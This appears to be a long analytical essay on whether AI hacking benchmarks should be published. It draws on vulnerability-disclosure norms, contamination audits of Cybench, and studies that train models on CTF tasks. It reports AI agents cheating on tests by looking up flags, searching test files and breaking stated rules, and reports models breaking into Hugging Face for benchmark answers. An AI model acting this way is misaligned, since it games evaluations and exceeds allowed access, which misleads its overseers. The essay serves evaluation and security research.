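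Their framework is still useful for ExploitGym. At about $260 per success, GPT-5.5 looks cheap compared with a specialist's wages, and an attacker could run many copies at once, which are both reasons to expect adoption. But the V8 tasks use the engine on its own, so an exploit that works there would still face Chrome's other protections. The attacker would also have to find people running the old version, deliver the exploit without being noticed and use the access. ExploitGym scores measure none of these steps. For an attacker who struggles with them, better access to exploits may help very little.

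### Evidence that would settle the question

A modified version of RAND's trial could measure how much a published benchmark helps attackers. Everyone would have the same open-weight model and the same public trackers, and half would also have the finished benchmark. They would all then try to exploit, in a closed environment, a flaw that isn't in the benchmark. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, about five times as many participants as RAND had. Measuring how long people take might require fewer people.

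Such a trial would miss the groups that build attack agents, who seem likely to gain the most. To estimate how much these groups would gain, researchers could give several teams the same model and budget, let only some use the benchmark, and test the resulting agents on held-out tasks. This experiment would be expensive, and it would need the same precautions as the tests themselves because every successful team would have built a better hacking agent.

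Security companies could look for an effect in real attacks by comparing attacks on the flaws in ExploitGym before and after May 2026 with attacks on similar flaws that the team didn't use from the same trackers. The 218 candidates the team left out from Chrome's tracker are an obvious comparison group, but an imperfect one, because the team kept only flaws it could reproduce and attackers may also prefer those. Attacks on browsers and kernels are also hard to detect from outside the victim's computer, so the companies would need evidence from investigations as well as counts of suspicious network traffic.

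An investigator might also find part of a benchmark among an attacker's files. The best evidence would be one of the triggering inputs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the OSV flaws, since those exact inputs didn't exist before the project. Investigators could share such finds through the widely accessible database that Aguirre and colleagues recommend for linking AI misuse to malicious activity. A match would show that the attacker had the file, but not that the attack would have failed without it. Finding no match would tell investigators less, because an attacker who learned from a task or tuned an agent on it would have no reason to keep the original.

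## Whether vulnerability-disclosure norms fit test tasks

Security researchers had rules for publishing dangerous details long before anyone tested AI systems on hacking. Teams that release benchmarks often cite these rules in their ethics statements to show that they told the right people and waited long enough. The rules work well for fixable flaws but give little guidance on the parts of a test that nobody can fix.

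### Full and coordinated disclosure

Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes everything at once, sometimes including an exploit. Supporters think vendors won't act without that pressure. Elias Levy's company, SecurityFocus, often posted exploits in its alerts while people were still trying to contact the vendor. Levy told Government Technology that many vendors call a flaw "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody writes an exploit. The objection is that attackers read the alerts too, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet.

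Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor learns of a flaw before the public does. In the older form of the practice, the vendor also chose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that finds flaws in widely used software, says its researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. With a deadline, the vendor still hears first but can't delay publication indefinitely.

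In October 2000, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, announced that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days even if no fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). But it would not release attack code, promising, "We will not distribute exploits" (quoted in Route Fifty, 2000).

### Current deadlines and exploit code

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a default wait of 45 days before CERT/CC publishes a flaw. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. The policy has no rule about exploit code.

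Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix for a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. If not, it publishes them on day 90, although the vendor can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. By July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a fix.

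Project Zero also publishes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates the flaw. It argues that administrators can use this code to decide which fixes to install first, and that security experts can use it to understand and detect attacks. It accepts that attackers might quickly reuse a complete exploit, but its own code usually covers only one step of an attack, so an attacker would nearly always have to do substantial extra work. Benchmark authors can therefore cite this practice to defend publishing an input that triggers a flaw, but not a reference solution that carries out the whole attack.

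Many benchmark teams publish on GitHub, whose rules on exploits came out of a dispute in March 2021. The researcher Nguyen Jang had posted code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released a fix about a week earlier, but attackers were breaking into servers that didn't have it yet. GitHub removed the code within hours. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, critics asked whether GitHub would have removed code that attacked another company's product. Others defended the removal because so many servers were still exposed.

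GitHub revised its policy that June. It now explicitly allows exploits and other material that both researchers and attackers could use, but forbids using the site to support an attack in progress, such as by delivering malicious code to victims. If attackers abuse legitimate research in this way on a large scale, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It removes material only as a last resort, and the owner can appeal. A benchmark full of exploits for patched flaws could therefore stay online, so its authors have to decide for themselves whether they have waited long enough to publish it.

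### Benchmarks that follow the norms

CyberGym took its flaws from public repositories and included only those with a fix at least three months old, about three times as long as Project Zero waits after a fix. Its agents also found 34 unreported flaws. The team told the developers about all of them and promised to withhold the triggering inputs until a fix appeared or 90 days had passed.

CyberGym is therefore stricter about old flaws than about new ones. The team could publish the triggering input for a new flaw on the day of the fix, when hardly anyone has installed it. That input would probably be more useful to an attacker than most of the inputs for old flaws.

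The three-month rule also depends on the fix working. While reproducing old flaws, CyberGym's agents produced 759 inputs that crashed supposedly fixed programs. The team examined these inputs and found that 18 of the original fixes were incomplete, and one of these flaws still affected the latest version of the software. It then ran the 759 inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. Other teams could run their triggering inputs on current software before a release, which takes little effort and would catch some failed fixes.

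*MobileCybench*, published in September 2026, covers more recent flaws. By then, maintainers had patched seven of the 23 new flaws and acknowledged five, and six had public CVEs. One of those six could have let a malicious app on someone's phone unlock their front door. The team released reference vulnerabilities for the five public flaws it had turned into runnable tasks. Each pairs a flawed version of the program with a fixed one. The team will add the others as their fixes come out, but it gives no release date for the agents' exploits and run logs.

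The rules differ most when a maintainer is slow. The table shows the earliest release under each rule for a flaw reported on day 0, assuming attackers aren't already using it and nobody grants an exception.

| Rule | What comes out | If the fix arrives on day 47 | If no fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Description of the flaw | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero | Technical details, often with proof-of-concept code | Day 77 | Day 90 |
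| CyberGym, flaws from public sources | A full task with a triggering input | About day 137 | Never |
| CyberGym, flaws the team found | Triggering input | Day 47 | Day 90 |
| MobileCybench, flaws the team found | Flawed and fixed versions | Day 47 | Never |

MobileCybench's rule resembles the older form of coordinated disclosure, in which the disclosure date depends on how quickly the maintainer acts. Project Zero gave that up because vendors were slow. Delay is a less serious problem for a benchmark, since its main purpose is to measure AI systems, and the team can still publish a short warning about a flaw without releasing the task. But the paper doesn't say when the team would do so, and maintainers hadn't yet confirmed 11 of the 23 flaws.

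The MobileCybench release also reveals which applications contain the flaws it withholds. Its public environments include the versions that the agents attacked, and the paper lists how many flaws agents found in each application. Similarly, Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which Project Zero names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Project Zero reasons that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that one exists. That argument was more convincing when finding the flaw took a specialist weeks. Someone who can run AI agents cheaply could use a list like MobileCybench's to choose which applications to target, although all 13 of its applications are open source and the attacker could try each in turn.

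### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Two students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, pointing out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

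*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that both sides were too quick to apply these ideas to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but for specific reasons. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret achieves little.

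These conditions don't hold in every field. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is closer to this case because it exploits social habits that no software update can change, such as recognising a colleague by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

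A hacking benchmark is AI research about software flaws, so this argument applies to only part of it. The flaws in CyberGym meet nearly all of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for safe disclosure. Their main worry, about social habits, doesn't apply to a memory error in a video program, but it is more relevant to what a benchmark shows about AI models and what someone could train with it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also object to two arguments that researchers often use to defend publishing: that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and that their own work adds only a little to what is already public. They would have researchers set both arguments aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to HackWorld's appeal to precedent, but it seems too strict for exploits that have been online for years, since no decision by the field can now remove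 them.

### Flaws that no single patch removes

Some of the tasks in SandboxEscapeBench rely on careless settings that administrators choose. A researcher following coordinated disclosure would have nobody in particular to tell, because thousands of separate organisations make the same mistake. The software's developers could make the default settings safer or add a warning, but they might reasonably reply that the program works as designed. When a vendor says it won't fix something, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the problem as an ordinary bug.

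Disclosure norms would therefore allow immediate publication of a weakness that may never disappear. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are more helpful. They support publishing well-known mistakes, which attackers can already read about, but would support waiting if a team found a new and dangerous combination of settings, even though no maintainer had asked for time.

A more common problem is a fix that few people have installed. One CyberGym setting imitates this period by giving the agent the patch. Project Zero's extra 30 days cover part of the period, but they are a poor guide for software that other companies build into their own products, because each company has to release its own update before its customers are safe. A benchmark team could check whether the main products that use the software have updated, instead of counting days only from the original fix.

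Suppose, for illustration, that half of the machines still at risk install a fix each month. Half would still be exposed after one month, when Project Zero publishes its details, one in eight after CyberGym's three months, and one in 64 after six months. Real users update less regularly, and some devices never get updates. Even so, waiting a few more months could greatly reduce the number of targets, and a benchmark of slightly older flaws would still test most of the same skills.

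Disclosure norms are least suited to findings about what a model can do. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the nearest equivalent of a maintainer is the model's developer, who can tighten its filters or watch for that use. Telling the developer before publishing, as Fang and colleagues did with OpenAI, is sensible. But the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people already have. In *MobileCybench*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 exploited six of the 19 flaws that the researchers could trace to an agent's attack. Patches will protect the affected applications, but they won't reduce the model's ability to find other flaws.

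Shevlane and Dafoe are right about this part of a test. Publishing it may still help defenders by alerting them to what the model can do, but testers can't justify publication by saying they waited for a fix. The same is true of a task environment that somebody could use to train a hacking model.

### Whether deadlines should change

Project Zero set its deadlines on the assumption that turning a report into a working attack takes a lot of skill. It argues that anyone with that skill could usually find another flaw to exploit, so publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference. Models that can build exploits from patches undermine this argument, because someone without the skill may now be able to use the report. Publishing an unfixed flaw on day 90 is therefore riskier than it was in 2019, which is a reason to give maintainers longer.

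Maintainers are also short of time. According to *MobileCybench*, agents now report flaws faster than maintainers can review them. Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws for a single Firefox release, about 10 times as many as the security fixes Mozilla shipped in a typical month of 2025. Reports to bounty platforms, which pay people for finding flaws, have more than doubled since early 2026, and some programmes have stopped paying. Shorter deadlines wouldn't give maintainers more time for this work.

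The case for shorter deadlines is that attackers can use the same models to find the same flaws. Project Zero introduced deadlines partly because attackers often discover flaws that researchers have already reported. MobileCybench offers some evidence that AI makes this more likely. Four of the 19 flaws were found by all five of its agents, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. An attacker running a similar agent would probably find those flaws too, so keeping them secret for 90 days may give users little protection.

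Other flaws were harder to find. When the agents had only the finished app and not its source code, three of the five each found a flaw that the others missed. A team could set short deadlines for flaws that every agent finds and longer ones for flaws that only one finds after many attempts. This method would need testing, since five agents following the same instructions are a small sample of what attackers might try.

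More than 100 companies said in an August open letter, covered by Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. This is a reason to fix flaws quickly, but a shorter deadline speeds up fixes only if maintainers can respond to it. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. If thousands of AI-written reports all arrive with deadlines, maintainers can no longer use deadlines to decide which to read first. Sorting the reports would probably help more than shortening the deadlines. MobileCybench's checks could do some of this sorting, because a maintainer can run a reported exploit and see what it breaks, but the checks took about 30 hours per application to write.

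A single deadline also combines decisions that researchers could make separately. A brief warning could come out early so that users can protect themselves. Technical details could follow soon after the fix, since attackers study patches anyway and most defenders don't have time to. Working exploits and benchmark tasks could wait much longer, because few defenders need them to install an update. Faster exploit writing is therefore a reason to publish warnings sooner and exploits later. Benchmark teams have a reason to resist waiting to publish tasks, since recent flaws are less likely to be in a model's training data. They could test models on recent flaws privately and release the tasks later.

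### The 2026 cryptography findings

AI laboratories faced a harder version of this choice in 2026, when their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody in immediate danger.

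Outsiders could also check the HAWK result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack is very easy to verify, because the researchers can send anyone their code and let them watch it recover secret keys. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

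The laboratories handled a later set of findings differently. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

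Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics but don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

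CERT/CC's exception for changes to technical standards fits this case better than a 90-day deadline. A replacement already exists, but every organisation that uses the old cryptography has to install it, which can take years. In this respect the weaknesses resemble the master-key problem more than an ordinary software flaw.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are because the details are secret. They also can't tell how long the companies took to report the weaknesses, or how long the secrecy has lasted, without the dates. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

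Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of the field, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement, which cites her. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but the companies make much the same point when they note that "American labs are not the only research labs".

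Goldwasser's argument about containment also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If other laboratories are likely to make the same discoveries, secrecy only gives people time to replace the old cryptography. The companies could say when they expect to publish the details, or what has to happen first, without revealing anything about the weaknesses. CERT/CC and Project Zero both make such a commitment when they receive or report an ordinary software flaw, but the joint statement doesn't include one.

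## Whether published tasks reach AI models and what they do there

Once a benchmark is public, a model can score higher because it remembers answers from training (training contamination) or finds them during the test (solution contamination). These higher scores don't mean the model is better at hacking. But training on the benchmark may also teach the model to attack software outside the test, which is a more serious problem than a misleading score.

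### Three effects that are easy to confuse

CAISI notes that solution contamination can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model, because the agent reads the live web during the test. The test environment may also contain the answer. CAISI once left a flag in a configuration file by mistake, and agents found it.

Each effect needs a different response. Cutting off internet access stops most lookups but doesn't remove what the model has already memorized. Fresh tasks keep memorized answers from helping, but only until someone publishes the new answers. Neither measure removes the effect of a real gain in skill, which would also raise the score on fresh tasks.

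Even specialists confuse the two kinds of contamination. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave a hacking agent a web search tool and tested it on a public benchmark of old university contest puzzles. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. On one puzzle, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags.

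*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls these 71 cases "memorization events", although the agent had looked up the answers. It also says that success fell by 29% when these events were removed, but that figure comes from a separate experiment on the original agent, which had no search tool. A benchmark team that relied on the survey might conclude that it needed new puzzles, but turning off web access would have prevented these cases.

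Whether a lookup should count as cheating depends on what the test is for. Real attackers have internet access, so an agent that finds a public exploit for an old flaw and gets it working has done something useful to an attacker. The result is misleading only if it is used to judge how the agent would do on flaws that have no public exploit, which was Rohlf's complaint about the GPT-4 result. Copying a flag from someone's write-up of a contest is different, because the flag doesn't give access to anything outside the contest.

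### Two audits of the same benchmark

Several teams have searched transcripts for cheating on Cybench, the public set of 40 CTF tasks. The results from CAISI and the security company Dreadnode are especially far apart.

In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported that CAISI had found successful lookups in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. The logs came from earlier evaluations CAISI ran for other purposes. An AI tool searched them for cheating, and people checked every case it flagged. The 0.3% represents four cases, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by the older o3, which implies that CAISI searched roughly 1,300 logs. CAISI presents the figure as a lower bound because the tool may have missed some cases.

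*Every Model Cheats*, published in July 2026 by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, gives a much larger estimate. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model attempted each task three times, with a different instruction about cheating each time, which produced 1,518 transcripts. An AI judge read every transcript, a simpler program searched for suspicious commands and queries, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The team dropped 23 transcripts because one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly quit without trying under one of the instructions.

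In the baseline runs, where the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). But 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%. All but one of the models tried to cheat at least once. An April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in only 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

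| | CAISI | Dreadnode, baseline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly older, with GPT-5 among the newest | 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Tasks | All 40 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Web access | Through general coding tools | Dedicated tools for searching and reading pages, plus coding tools |
| What counted | A success that came from an online solution | A success in any run where the agent tried to find the answer online or in the test's own files |
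| Share of successes | Not given | 37.1% |
| Share of all runs | 0.3% | 15.4% |

CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of successful runs. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of its baseline runs, which is a fairer figure to compare with CAISI's but still about 50 times as high.

Internet access probably explains much of the rest. CAISI's agents could reach the web only by writing commands to fetch pages. Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine and didn't tell them what not to search for. Of the 167 baseline runs in which an agent tried to cheat, 161 involved the web. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged this behaviour.

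CAISI and Dreadnode also defined cheating differently. CAISI counted a run only if the model solved the task by using a solution it had found. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the agent had, for example, put the name of the contest into a search query, even if the search turned up nothing useful. Some of the 78 cheated passes are therefore probably genuine solutions by agents that had also looked for help.

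The last difference is that the two audits tested different sets of models. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by looking up answers, and CAISI describes them as more recent and more capable than the rest. At least one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was in both audits, with no successful lookups in CAISI's and no attempts at cheating in Dreadnode's, so newer models probably account for some of the increase. But Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic link between how many tasks a model could solve and how often it tried to cheat, so better models don't necessarily cheat more.

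Neither audit can separate these causes. Dreadnode could measure the effect of the definitions fairly easily by applying CAISI's rule to its existing transcripts. Measuring the effect of the tools would require new runs with the same models and tasks but no search engine.

The UK's AI Security Institute also looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's runs, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks when its instructions didn't forbid it, and on 30.4% or 8.7% when they did. The institute's tasks come with rules, so its figure is more comparable to the last two rates. The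 institute's definition of cheating is broader than solution contamination because it includes attacks on systems that aren't part of the task.

### How far lookups inflate the score

Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because the model passed 10 tasks but only two without cheating. This assumes that it would have failed the other eight if it hadn't cheated, but the runs with stricter instructions suggest that it would have passed some of them.

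In one set of runs, the prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. GPT-5.4 then passed 11 tasks, nine of them with no signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks, none with signs of cheating. Without the instruction, it passed 19 tasks, 11 of them with signs of cheating, so it had been looking up answers to puzzles that it could mostly solve by itself.

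A harsher prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Across all the models, the share of runs in which models tried to cheat fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 18.6% with the milder prompt and 8.5% with the harsher one. The rate of clean solutions rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the milder prompt and 34.4% with the harsher one. If these higher rates are closer to what the models can do, cheating added about six or seven percentage points to the average score, less than half of the 15 points that Kouremetis and colleagues attribute to it.

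That estimate is rough. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the researchers think two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. The harsher prompt may also have made some models too cautious. Opus 4.8, for example, solved 14 tasks under it, down from 20. Averages over 22 models are steadier than individual results like these.

Instructions against cheating are easy to add but only partly effective. Under the harsher prompt, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents searched the test's own files for answers rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

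Disconnecting the agent from the internet is more reliable, but it can still fail with the strongest models. According to OpenAI (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face in July to look for answers to ExploitGym had started without direct internet access.

Developers seldom say how they deal with this. Kouremetis and colleagues read the published documentation of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four report on hacking ability, but none mentions checking those results for cheating. They cite Claude Opus 4.6, whose near-perfect Cybench score led Anthropic to call the benchmark saturated. In Dreadnode's runs, the same model solved between 12 and 17 of the 23 tasks cleanly, depending on the prompt. It had only one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each task, so its lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's was wrong. But readers can't tell how many of the successes Anthropic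 counted, if any, came from looking up solutions.

### Whether models remember the answers

A transcript shows when a model looks something up, but often not when it relies on memory. The most direct evidence of what a model could have memorized would be its training data. In 2024, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* argued that developers who publish results on public tests should either release their training data or say how much of each test it contains, and observed that they often did neither. When they do neither, outsiders have to infer what a model remembers from its behavior.

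In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for six recent models and 240 CTF challenges. They traced each flag to where it first appeared. In 127 cases, the flag appeared in the model's own reasoning before any tool had displayed it. Human reviewers examined all 127 and judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. The other three were a leak, a guess and a case the reviewers couldn't classify.

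On this evidence, models rarely output a memorized flag. Use of a memorized method is probably more common and would be much harder to detect, because a model trained on a puzzle's solution can carry out the steps in a transcript that looks like an ordinary successful attack. Nine is therefore the minimum number of solutions that depended on memory.

Milner and colleagues also checked whether a visible attack came before each flag, and found one for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the others were legitimate, because an agent can find the flag in some easy challenges without attacking anything. The team tried to identify the unsupported flags automatically by searching for keywords in the command that produced each flag. The search picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the properly earned ones, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The same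 command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, so the auditor has to read what came before it.

Lee and colleagues entered agents in live hacking contests, whose puzzles no model could have seen. Agents running on three older models, including GPT-4.1, solved 6.3% of the live puzzles and 14.4% of those in the old benchmark. They may have done better on the benchmark because the models had memorized some of its puzzles or because its puzzles were easier, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

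In another experiment, they told the agents to use only their own reasoning and no prior knowledge of the puzzle. Two models then solved 35 of 360 attempted puzzles instead of 49, which is where the 29% figure comes from. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, a difference this large could easily be chance. The instruction is also odd, because a model may be unable to separate what it remembers about a puzzle from what it knows about security, so it might have ignored security knowledge it was allowed to use.

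### Comparing public and held-out scores

Splitting a benchmark into public and private tasks can reveal training contamination if the two sets are equally hard. A team can make them roughly equal in difficulty by choosing at random which tasks to publish. But hacking benchmarks are small, so scores on the two sets can differ widely by chance.

Suppose a team publishes 40 tasks and holds out another 40, and a model would solve about half of each set if it had seen neither. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it tends to vary by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or 7.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(7.9² + 7.9²), or 11.2 points. To be significant at the 95% level, the gap has to exceed 1.96 times that, or about 22 points.

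The model would have to solve nine more public tasks than held-out ones for the difference to be statistically significant. If it solved 24 public tasks (60%) and 16 held-out ones (40%), many readers would find the difference suspicious, but it wouldn't be significant.

The test would also often miss real contamination. If having seen the public tasks raised a model's score by 22 points, the measured gap would still fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. The team would need about 390 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. ExploitGym is big enough for that, but most hacking benchmarks aren't. SandboxEscapeBench's public release has 18 tasks, so even with a matching private set of 18, the gap would have to be about 33 points to be statistically significant.

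Running each task several times averages out the luck of individual attempts, but a task that is too hard for the model will stay too hard however often the model tries. If one set happened to get more of the hard tasks, repetition would make the misleading gap in scores look more certain.

Testing a second model, which finished training before the tasks came out, would help to show whether one set was easier. If the older model does equally well on both sets and the newer one doesn't, contamination becomes the more likely explanation. However, the second model's scores add noise. If all four scores varied independently around 50%, the newer model's gap between the sets would have to exceed the older one's by about 31 points to stand out from the noise. The real threshold would be lower because different models' scores on the same tasks are usually somewhat correlated.

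The team should run these comparisons without internet access, because a model that looks up the answers will produce the same gap as one that remembers them. If training on the public tasks made the model a better hacker in general, both scores would rise and the gap might not change, so even a perfect comparison could miss the improvement.

### Training a model on hacking tasks

To find out whether the material teaches real skill, researchers have to train a model on some tasks and test it on others. Two related projects, mostly by researchers at Amazon, did this in August 2025. Both trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on 323 tasks from three public CTF benchmarks, including Cybench.

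Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, started with 658 contest puzzles from a public teaching archive. They used an AI model to turn the puzzles into running environments with automatic checks, which can take an expert up to an hour per puzzle. They then had two other open-weight models attempt the puzzles, kept 486 of the successful runs, and trained Qwen3 to imitate them. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, solved 71 of the 323 test tasks (22.0%) before this training and 103 (31.9%) after it.

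The team had removed three puzzles that overlapped with the tests, so the model wasn't just repeating answers from its new training material. The evidence of improvement is clearest on the easiest tasks. On InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of puzzles for high-school students, the model went from solving 60 of 91 tasks to solving 76, which is very unlikely to be luck. On Cybench it went from two of 40 to seven, a change that could be luck.

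The second project, *Cyber-Zero*, used no running environments. Its training material came from 6,188 write-ups, which are contestants' published accounts of how they solved a puzzle. The researchers left out contests that the test benchmarks covered. One AI model played a contestant, and another, which had the write-up, made up what the contestant's computer would have displayed. After training on 9,464 of these invented sessions, the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 108 of the 323 tasks (33.4%).

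*Cyber-Zero* showed that written solutions can improve a model even without the environments. Environments with automatic checks led to nearly the same improvement from about a twentieth as many examples, but a benchmark team that removed the solutions from a release would still make it less useful for training. When Zhuo and colleagues gave six models write-ups as hints for the *CTF-Dojo* puzzles, the average number solved rose from 168 to 217, and every extra success is another example to train on.

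Some of the improvement may have little to do with hacking, because a model has to operate the test's tools correctly to score at all. *Cyber-Zero* also trained a small model that other researchers had specialised for software repair, and its score on InterCode-CTF rose from zero to 46.2%. The general coding model it was built from had scored 34.1% without any hacking practice. The repair model had probably lost the ability to work in the required format, and most of its apparent gain came from recovering it. The Qwen3 models didn't start from zero, so this can't explain as much of their improvement, but neither project compared its training with practice on tasks unrelated to security.

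Both projects also trained models to copy successful runs. Neither used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, although Zhuo and colleagues call it a natural next step for *CTF-Dojo*. Both used contest puzzles, from which a model would learn less about real software than from a collection of browser flaws. Their models were also weak by late-2026 standards. None solved more than 20% of Cybench after training, while agents running on GLM-5.2 have since solved 97.5%. A model that can already solve nearly all the puzzles would learn little from more of them.

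One more set of puzzles probably wouldn't add much even for a weaker model. In *CTF-Dojo*, the largest model's score rose roughly in proportion to the number of runs it was trained on, by about 0.02 percentage points per run. A new benchmark of 40 puzzles that supplied two successful runs per puzzle would therefore raise the score by less than two points. This extrapolation is crude, but a small gain is plausible because thousands of puzzles and write-ups are already free. Tasks that require a complete exploit for a browser or an operating system are much scarcer, and a strong model still fails many of them. Publishing several hundred of those, as ExploitGym did, could make more difference to training. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much.

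Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that *CTF-Dojo* lowers the technical barrier to training hacking agents, and they describe wide access to advanced hacking ability as "not only possible but imminent". They still committed to releasing the code and data pipeline, arguing that open research with safeguards remains essential. The decision is easy to defend for puzzles at this level, because the archive and the write-ups were public before the project began. The pipeline is the more significant release, because it can turn other people's puzzles into training environments as they come out.

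### Keeping the material out of training data

Developers can leave hacking tasks out of their training data if they can recognise them. Canary strings are meant to mark such tasks, but developers haven't honoured them consistently. Google chose to filter in another way. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters by canary string, yet Claude Opus 4.5 can recite the one from BIG-bench. That string also appears in many other benchmarks and articles, so a model that can recite it doesn't show whether its developer trained on a particular hacking test.

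If developers did filter out dangerous material, it could make a lasting difference. The best evidence comes from biology, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their training text. Some were trained on the full collection, and others on versions without documents that suggested knowledge related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main collection. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a second AI model, which kept the harmless ones.

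The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions from WMDP, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also substantially resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

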